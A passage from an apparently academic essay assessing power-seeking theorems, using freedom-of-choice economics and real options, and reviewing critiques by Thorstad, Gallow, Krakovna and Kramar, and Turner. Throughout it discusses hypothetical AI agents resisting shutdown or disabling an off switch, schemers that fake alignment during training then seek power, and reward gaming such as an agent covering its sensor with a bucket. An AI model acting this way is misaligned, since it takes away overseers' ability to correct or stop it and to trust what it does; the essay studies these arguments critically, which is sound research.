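The rule needs some limit on which goals to consider, because someone can write a reward function that depends on any difference. It should count only differences that matter to goals the agent might plausibly have, and it has to apply to both sides. If A and B differ only in which corner of a warehouse the robot stops in, we may have to count them as one option too, and then neither side has an advantage.

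Thorstad is therefore right that drawing shutdown as a single state proves little. The argument also needs the premise that plausible goals distinguish among many outcomes in which the agent keeps running and few in which it is shut down. This seems likely for most tasks people give machines, but it is an assumption about goals, and the orbit theorems were attractive because they seemed not to need assumptions of that kind.

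### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists who study freedom of choice reached a similar problem from the opposite direction. They didn't start by counting options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started with three conditions on how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, and found that together the conditions leave no alternative to counting:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
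- **Monotonicity.** A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The proof can be illustrated with ways of getting to work. By the first axiom, {train} and {car} rank equally. Adding the bus to both means that {train, bus} and {car, bus} rank equally. The menus {bus} and {bicycle} also rank equally, and adding the car to both means that {car, bus} and {car, bicycle} do too. So {train, bus} ranks equally with {car, bicycle}, and the same steps show that any two menus of equal size rank equally. For menus of different sizes, the second axiom implies that {bus, car} ranks above {bus}. Adding the train to both shows that a menu of three ranks above a menu of two.

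On the fork, this rule gives {A, B} more freedom than {L}, and {L1, L2, L3} more than {A, B}.

Pattanaik and Xu called the rule a "naive principle of simply counting". According to van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they saw their theorem as a kind of impossibility result, showing that at least one of the axioms must be rejected, and they suspected it was independence. By the first axiom, {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom, so by independence {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} do too. Yet a choice between two cars that differ only in colour seems to offer less freedom than a choice between a car and a train.

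Some critics responded by bringing in preferences, as Jones and Sugden had already done in 1982. Jones and Sugden's test was whether some reasonable person would strictly prefer an option to everything else on the menu. This is close to the rule that a state space should record only differences a goal could depend on. But it conflicts with the first axiom, which they had also proposed and which ranks all single-item menus equally. If every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop, adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, while adding hopping to {walk} doesn't. The menu {walk} then offers as much freedom as {walk, hop}, which offers more than {hop}, so the freedom of a single-item menu depends on which option it contains.

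### Measuring diversity

Other economists tried to measure how different the options are without using preferences, and Van Hees reviews several of these attempts. Marlies Ahlert treated options as points in space and measured the size of the smallest convex region that contains them all. Rosenbaum used the distance between the two options furthest apart. Both measures ignore near-duplicates, but they also ignore the options between the extremes. By these measures, citizens who may express only the most extreme political opinions on the left and the right have as much freedom of speech as citizens who may also express every moderate view.

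Pattanaik and Xu returned to the problem in 2000. They took as given which pairs of options are similar, and counted the smallest number of groups a menu can be sorted into so that each group contains only options similar to each other. This puts the two cars in one group, but it ignores degrees of difference, because any two options are either similar or not. Van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus then offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

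He tried to account for how much options differ by supposing that we know the distance between any two of them. He kept the first axiom and weakened independence. If two menus are equal, adding the same item to both should favour the menu that the item is further from. If one menu is already better, and the new item is at least as far from it as from the other, that menu should stay better. He first measured the distance from an item to a menu as the distance to the closest item on that menu.

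These modest conditions contradict each other. Consider holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks:

1. The menus {1} and {4} are equal. A three-week holiday is further from one week than from four, so {1, 3} is better than {3, 4}.
2. A two-week holiday is one week from the closest item on either menu. Adding it to both leaves {1, 2, 3} better than {2, 3, 4}.
3. Now start again from {1} and {4}, but add two weeks first and three weeks second. By the same reasoning, {2, 3, 4} is better than {1, 2, 3}.

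Using the furthest item instead of the closest also leads to a contradiction. Van Hees concludes that the results are mainly negative and notes that the philosopher Ian Carter denies that diversity should affect measures of freedom at all.

Averaging over possible goals can represent how similar states are without defining distances between them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three colours of the light have independent rewards and a 90% chance that they all have the same reward. POWER at the landing is then 0.525, slightly above the value for a single shutdown state and well below the junction's 0.667. The landing overtakes the junction only if the chance that colour matters is above two thirds. But someone has to choose that probability, and the orbit theorems can't hold it fixed, because permuting the rewards also transfers the similarity to states that have nothing in common.

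### Sensors and empowerment

Empowerment doesn't involve goals, so it treats outcomes as separate whenever the sensor can distinguish them, even if no one cares about the difference. An agent on the landing has 1.58 bits of empowerment if the sensor reports the colour of the light, and none if it reports only that the machine is off.

A coarse sensor can also hide differences that matter. Suppose the sensor shows only whether the machine is on or off, and the machine stays on at both A and B. An agent at the junction then has zero empowerment, the same as in L, even if A cures a disease and B spreads it. Similarly, in the earlier grid example, pushing the box raised empowerment only if the agent could sense it.

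A robot's designer can choose sensors that track what its task requires, but then has to think about goals after all. Evolution has shaped animals' sensors, which gives some reason to expect them to register what affects survival. The choice of sensor is therefore less arbitrary for the biological hypothesis than for a robot with a general-purpose camera. Such a camera records many details that no task requires, and empowerment counts every one that the robot can control, as it did with the seven irrelevant switches.

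### Why duplicates add nothing to a real option

A traveller who values options by their payoffs doesn't have this problem. If the three colours of shutdown are all worth the same unknown amount to her, the best of the three is worth that amount too. Her average payoff on the landing is 1/2 whether or not she can choose the colour, so the choice has an option value of zero.

The same is true of the widget factory. If the firm could paint the factory any of a hundred colours, and the colour affected neither the cost nor the price of widgets, the right to build would still be worth $773. An engineer might list the hundred differently coloured factories separately, but an option's value depends on the best payoff available in each possible future. Likewise, under Kreps's second condition on menus, if L2 adds nothing to {L1}, it adds nothing to any larger menu that contains L1.

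An analyst can still reintroduce the error by assuming that the payoffs are independent. The traveller would then expect 3/4 from the best of the three colours and would pay up to 1/4 for a choice that is worth nothing to her. But this is a mistake about her own payoffs, which she could correct by asking whether she would ever prefer one colour to another. The firm could correct the same mistake by checking whether widgets from red factories sell for more than widgets from blue ones.

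## What a claim about most goals says about a particular agent

Suppose everyone agrees on which states to count separately, and that most permutations of any reward function favour going right at the fork. That is still only a fact about a set of reward functions. To predict what one machine will do takes a longer argument:

1. Most permutations of a reward function favour keeping options open.
2. The agent's actual goal is like a random draw from those permutations.
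3. So the agent will probably keep its options open.

The theorems prove the first step for environments with the right symmetries. The second step is an assumption about how agents come to have their goals, and most of the dispute is about whether it holds. In the abstract of his thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggest a deployed agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. The paper by Turner and colleagues is more cautious and makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

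### From a count to a probability

The count becomes a probability only for someone who thinks all the permutations are equally likely. Tarsney justifies treating them that way as a model of ignorance about an agent's final goals. But designers don't pick rewards at random, and people who know something about the design aren't ignorant in this sense.

For example, suppose a designer wants a machine to shut down when its shift ends, so she assigns 3 to L, 1 to A and 0 to B. The machine has a 90% chance of ending up with exactly this goal and a 10% chance of ending up with one of the six arrangements at random. The probability that it goes right is then 10% × 2/3, or about 7%. With a hundred exits on the right, it would be 9.9%. The number of exits on the right matters only when the design fails, so the probability stays below 10% however many there are.

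Even a 7% chance that a machine will resist shutdown could be too high to accept, and Tarsney describes an argument that requires no more than this. Its premises are that agents tend to seek power by default, that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goals, and that it is hard to be confident of having given an agent the right ones. The conclusion is that developers shouldn't be extremely confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained the tendency to seek power out of it. Tarsney is unsure how hard it will be to train out.

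### Premise shifting

Thorstad thinks the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe needs what he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown. On his reading, they help only at a later stage of the argument, as an answer to someone who says we could switch off a machine that was trying to take over, and they don't show that a machine would try to.

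Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. One could support this by arguing that an agent needs resources to keep its options open and needs to stop people from closing them off. Thorstad replies that disempowering people might itself close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. And an agent can value its options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

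This objection is stronger on the degree of power-seeking than on the order of the premises. The theorems don't assume that an agent is already trying to disempower anyone. Russell's coffee robot has a harmless goal but still has a reason to disable its off switch, which puts it in conflict with anyone who wants to use it. But how far the robot would go depends on what it would lose by resisting and what else its goal includes, and we can't learn either from a count of permutations.

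### Motivational inertness

Thorstad's other main objection targets the second step of the argument. In the environment with a shutdown state and two rooms, he imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. The agent shuts itself down. If the 3 were swapped with one of the 1s, it would enter the right room, and if the 3 were swapped with one of the 2s, it would enter the left. The environment has eight states, so shutdown gets the 3 in only one in eight of the possible arrangements. But the agent acts on the values it actually has, and Thorstad calls facts about permutations of those values "motivationally inert".

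A defender could reply that she is lucky to have those values, because a slightly different design or training environment would have given her one of the other arrangements. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to read the argument, and he tests it on his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had the swapped values, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of arrangements that favour a crime from a half to three quarters, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

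The proofs don't show that an agent could easily have had a permuted version of its actual goal. Their model doesn't include training or the learning of values, so it can't show which other goals the agent might easily have had.

He himself goes further and expects a superintelligent agent to conclude reliably that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity, even if its capacity for moral learning and its training data are far from perfect. That too is an assumption about training. No one has yet trained a superintelligence, so we lack the kind of experience that people have with how different upbringings affect children.

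### What random desires would imply

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants the second step for the sake of argument and asks what would follow. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. We expect every outcome to satisfy her equally well on average, and we think each is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Knowing how much she likes some outcomes doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others.

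Gallow proves that if Sia must choose between two complete courses of action, she is equally likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the theorems. At the fork, the plan that ends at L is as likely to rank above the plan that ends at A as below it, and the same is true when L is compared with B. Going right has the advantage only because two of the three plans begin that way.

When there are more than two plans, or several choices in a row, he finds three biases:

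- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome, another to a coin flip between two other outcomes, and a third to an even draw from three more. If her desires for the six outcomes are independent and follow the same normal (bell-curve) distribution, she chooses the certain outcome 37.5% of the time, the coin flip 32% and the draw 30%.
- **Keeping her current desires.** Suppose Sia can choose between two outcomes with the desires she has, or adopt new desires that will make her choose the first. If she also cares which desires she ends up with, there are three possible results to compare, and two of them involve keeping her desires. With identically distributed values, she keeps them two times out of three.
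- **Having more choices later.** Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

These biases don't guarantee what an agent will do. Gallow shows that in a single decision among n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so with three acts none falls below 25%. An act favored by a bias can also still be unlikely. Gallow points out that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

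Having more choices later isn't the same as staying safe. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, since she can stop before any one of the rounds or play them all. If she is equally likely to follow each plan, she has a 10/11 chance of playing at least once and a 47% chance of surviving.

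Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology, cognitive enhancement or resources. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the view that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

Gallow's results depend on how he samples the agent's desires. Treating them as independent is hard to defend, because an agent that likes one outcome will usually like similar ones. When critics of his draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to his probability distribution over desires, he asked which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair question for anyone who says that "most" goals favour something.

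### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) replaces the draw from all permutations with a draw from a smaller set, the agent's "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's learned behaviour in training is optimal. The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

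In their model, the agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't get back to any state it visited in training. Training didn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so rearranging them gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose carrying on lets the agent reach any of n states and keep returning to it. As at the fork with several exits, we can swap the reward of shutdown with the reward of each of these states, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

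The proof requires the agent to be patient enough that its discounted visits to each of those states add up to more than one. If the agent can stay in a state that is ten steps away, a discount rate of 0.83 is enough.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and invite others to relax them. Besides the patience and the break with training, they assume that:

- the agent learns a goal at all
- training selects that goal at random from the compatible set
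- there are finitely many states and actions
- no reward is negative.

The last assumption matters more than it seems, because their agent collects the shutdown reward only once, whereas at the fork it collects the reward of L forever. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can shut down, or move in one step to A or B and stay there. If the three options have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, in any order, the agent prefers to carry on in all six arrangements, because a reward of 1 at every step is worth more than a single 3. Subtracting 4 from each reward gives −1, −3 and −4, and the agent then prefers shutdown in all six, because it ends the negative rewards. At the original fork, the same subtraction wouldn't change any agent's choice.

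CoinRun is evidence against the assumption that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. If it did, the rewards in new states would be unrelated to those in training, and the agent would head for whichever new state happened to score highest. The actual agent did what it had practised, and the goal it learned had a simple relation to its training, though it wasn't the goal its designers wanted. To predict whether trained agents will avoid shutdown, we need to know how they generalise, which we can't learn by counting compatible goals.

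### Turner's later doubts

Turner now makes a similar criticism himself. In his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he attacks the argument that training will probably produce "schemers", AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own. According to the argument, many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour, so training will probably find one compatible with scheming.

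Turner's counterexample is a neural network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that gets those 992 right can give any answers to the rest, so almost all such functions are wrong about most new problems. The network learned to add, although the counting argument implies that it should have learned one of these wrong functions. He thinks a sound argument would have to count the settings of a network's parameters that produce each kind of behaviour, which is much harder than counting functions.

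In the essay, he also criticises his own work, calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and citing both of his power-seeking papers. He says he "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because he had accepted that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward.

Turner isn't retracting the proofs, and he says he isn't arguing that alignment is easy. He still worries about people turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects, about governments misusing them, and about concentration of power. The essay excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, which are the systems most like those in the theorems. He thinks more highly of his paper with Tadepalli on retargetable decision rules, which he thinks is informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that care about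 outcomes.

The addition example refutes the general rule that training probably finds a function with the properties shared by most of the compatible functions. It doesn't show whether the goals that training finds will favour keeping options open.

### Goals that are hard to specify

One reply to all these objections does not depend on goals being drawn at random. According to Thorstad, defenders of the argument from power-seeking say that it is difficult to identify useful goals for which power would not be valuable. If that is right, designers could choose a goal with great care and still fail, mostly by choosing one for which power is valuable. In Russell's example, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person several tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

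The claim is plausible for shutdown. People build machines to do things, so under a useful goal, some outcome of staying on will usually be better than being off. To make an agent accept shutdown, its designers have to make shutdown better than anything it could achieve by staying on, but only when someone wants it off. If shutdown were always better, the agent would switch itself off at once. The design has to work even in situations the designers didn't foresee, and this difficulty doesn't depend on the number of states.

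In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objected to the theorems' "designer neutrality". We want to know what will happen given the choices designers will make. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgement. Choosing the right reward function may be hard for them, he wrote, but "this must be argued for, not assumed".

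He accepts that small failures happen. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he thinks such failures come from simple systems and crude rewards, and that language models understand instructions well enough to avoid disastrous readings of them. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This answer is weak evidence of how agents will behave, because a model can describe the right action and then do something else when it has a task to finish. The working paper itself treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate requirements.

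*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could strengthen bad goals. If a system already has ambitious goals of its own and expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, it will behave well during training and earn high rewards. Those rewards reinforce the goals that motivated the good behaviour. Once the system detects that training is over, it can seek power more directly. This account replaces the random draw with a specific mechanism. But it starts with a system that already has the wrong goals, so it better explains why those goals would survive training than how they would arise.

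### Where the weights come from

These arguments and the older traditions all require choosing which goals or tastes to count and how much weight to give each.

| Approach | What it counts | Basis for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit theorems | Every permutation of a reward function | Symmetry |
| Gallow | All possible desires | Ignorance about the agent |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Goals that fit the training | A random draw |
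| Real options | Possible payoffs | The investor's beliefs |
| Kreps | Tastes that explain a ranking of menus | The person's own choices |
| Jones and Sugden | Preferences a reasonable person might have | No probabilities |

The investor's weights are subjective, but she has a reason to get them right. If the widget firm builds at once because it badly overestimates the chance of a price rise, it can expect to lose money. Similarly, someone deciding whether to deploy an AI agent needs to know how likely her training process is to produce each kind of goal. Symmetric weights are right for her only if she has no information about that.

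Kreps works backwards from choices to what could explain them, and Krakovna and Kramar similarly ask which goals would explain an agent's behaviour in training. In both cases, many different answers fit the evidence, but only Krakovna and Kramar assume that those answers are equally likely.

Jones and Sugden's 1982 proposal would exclude goals that no reasonable person would have, such as those of Thorstad's robber. For a machine, the closest equivalent would be to count only the goals that some realistic training process could produce. This could easily leave neither direction with a majority. Suppose the rewards at the fork are 3, 1 and 0, and designers always make sure that shutdown isn't the worst outcome. Four of the six arrangements remain, and two favour left and two favour right.

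Researchers could also measure the weights. They could train many agents in the same environment, permute the rewards between runs, put each agent in states it hasn't seen before, and count how many keep their options open. No paper on either side of this dispute reports such an experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026. If goals in new situations are like random draws, the share of agents that avoid shutdown should rise with the number of places where they could settle. If agents mostly carry on with what they practised, as the CoinRun agent did, adding places should make little difference.
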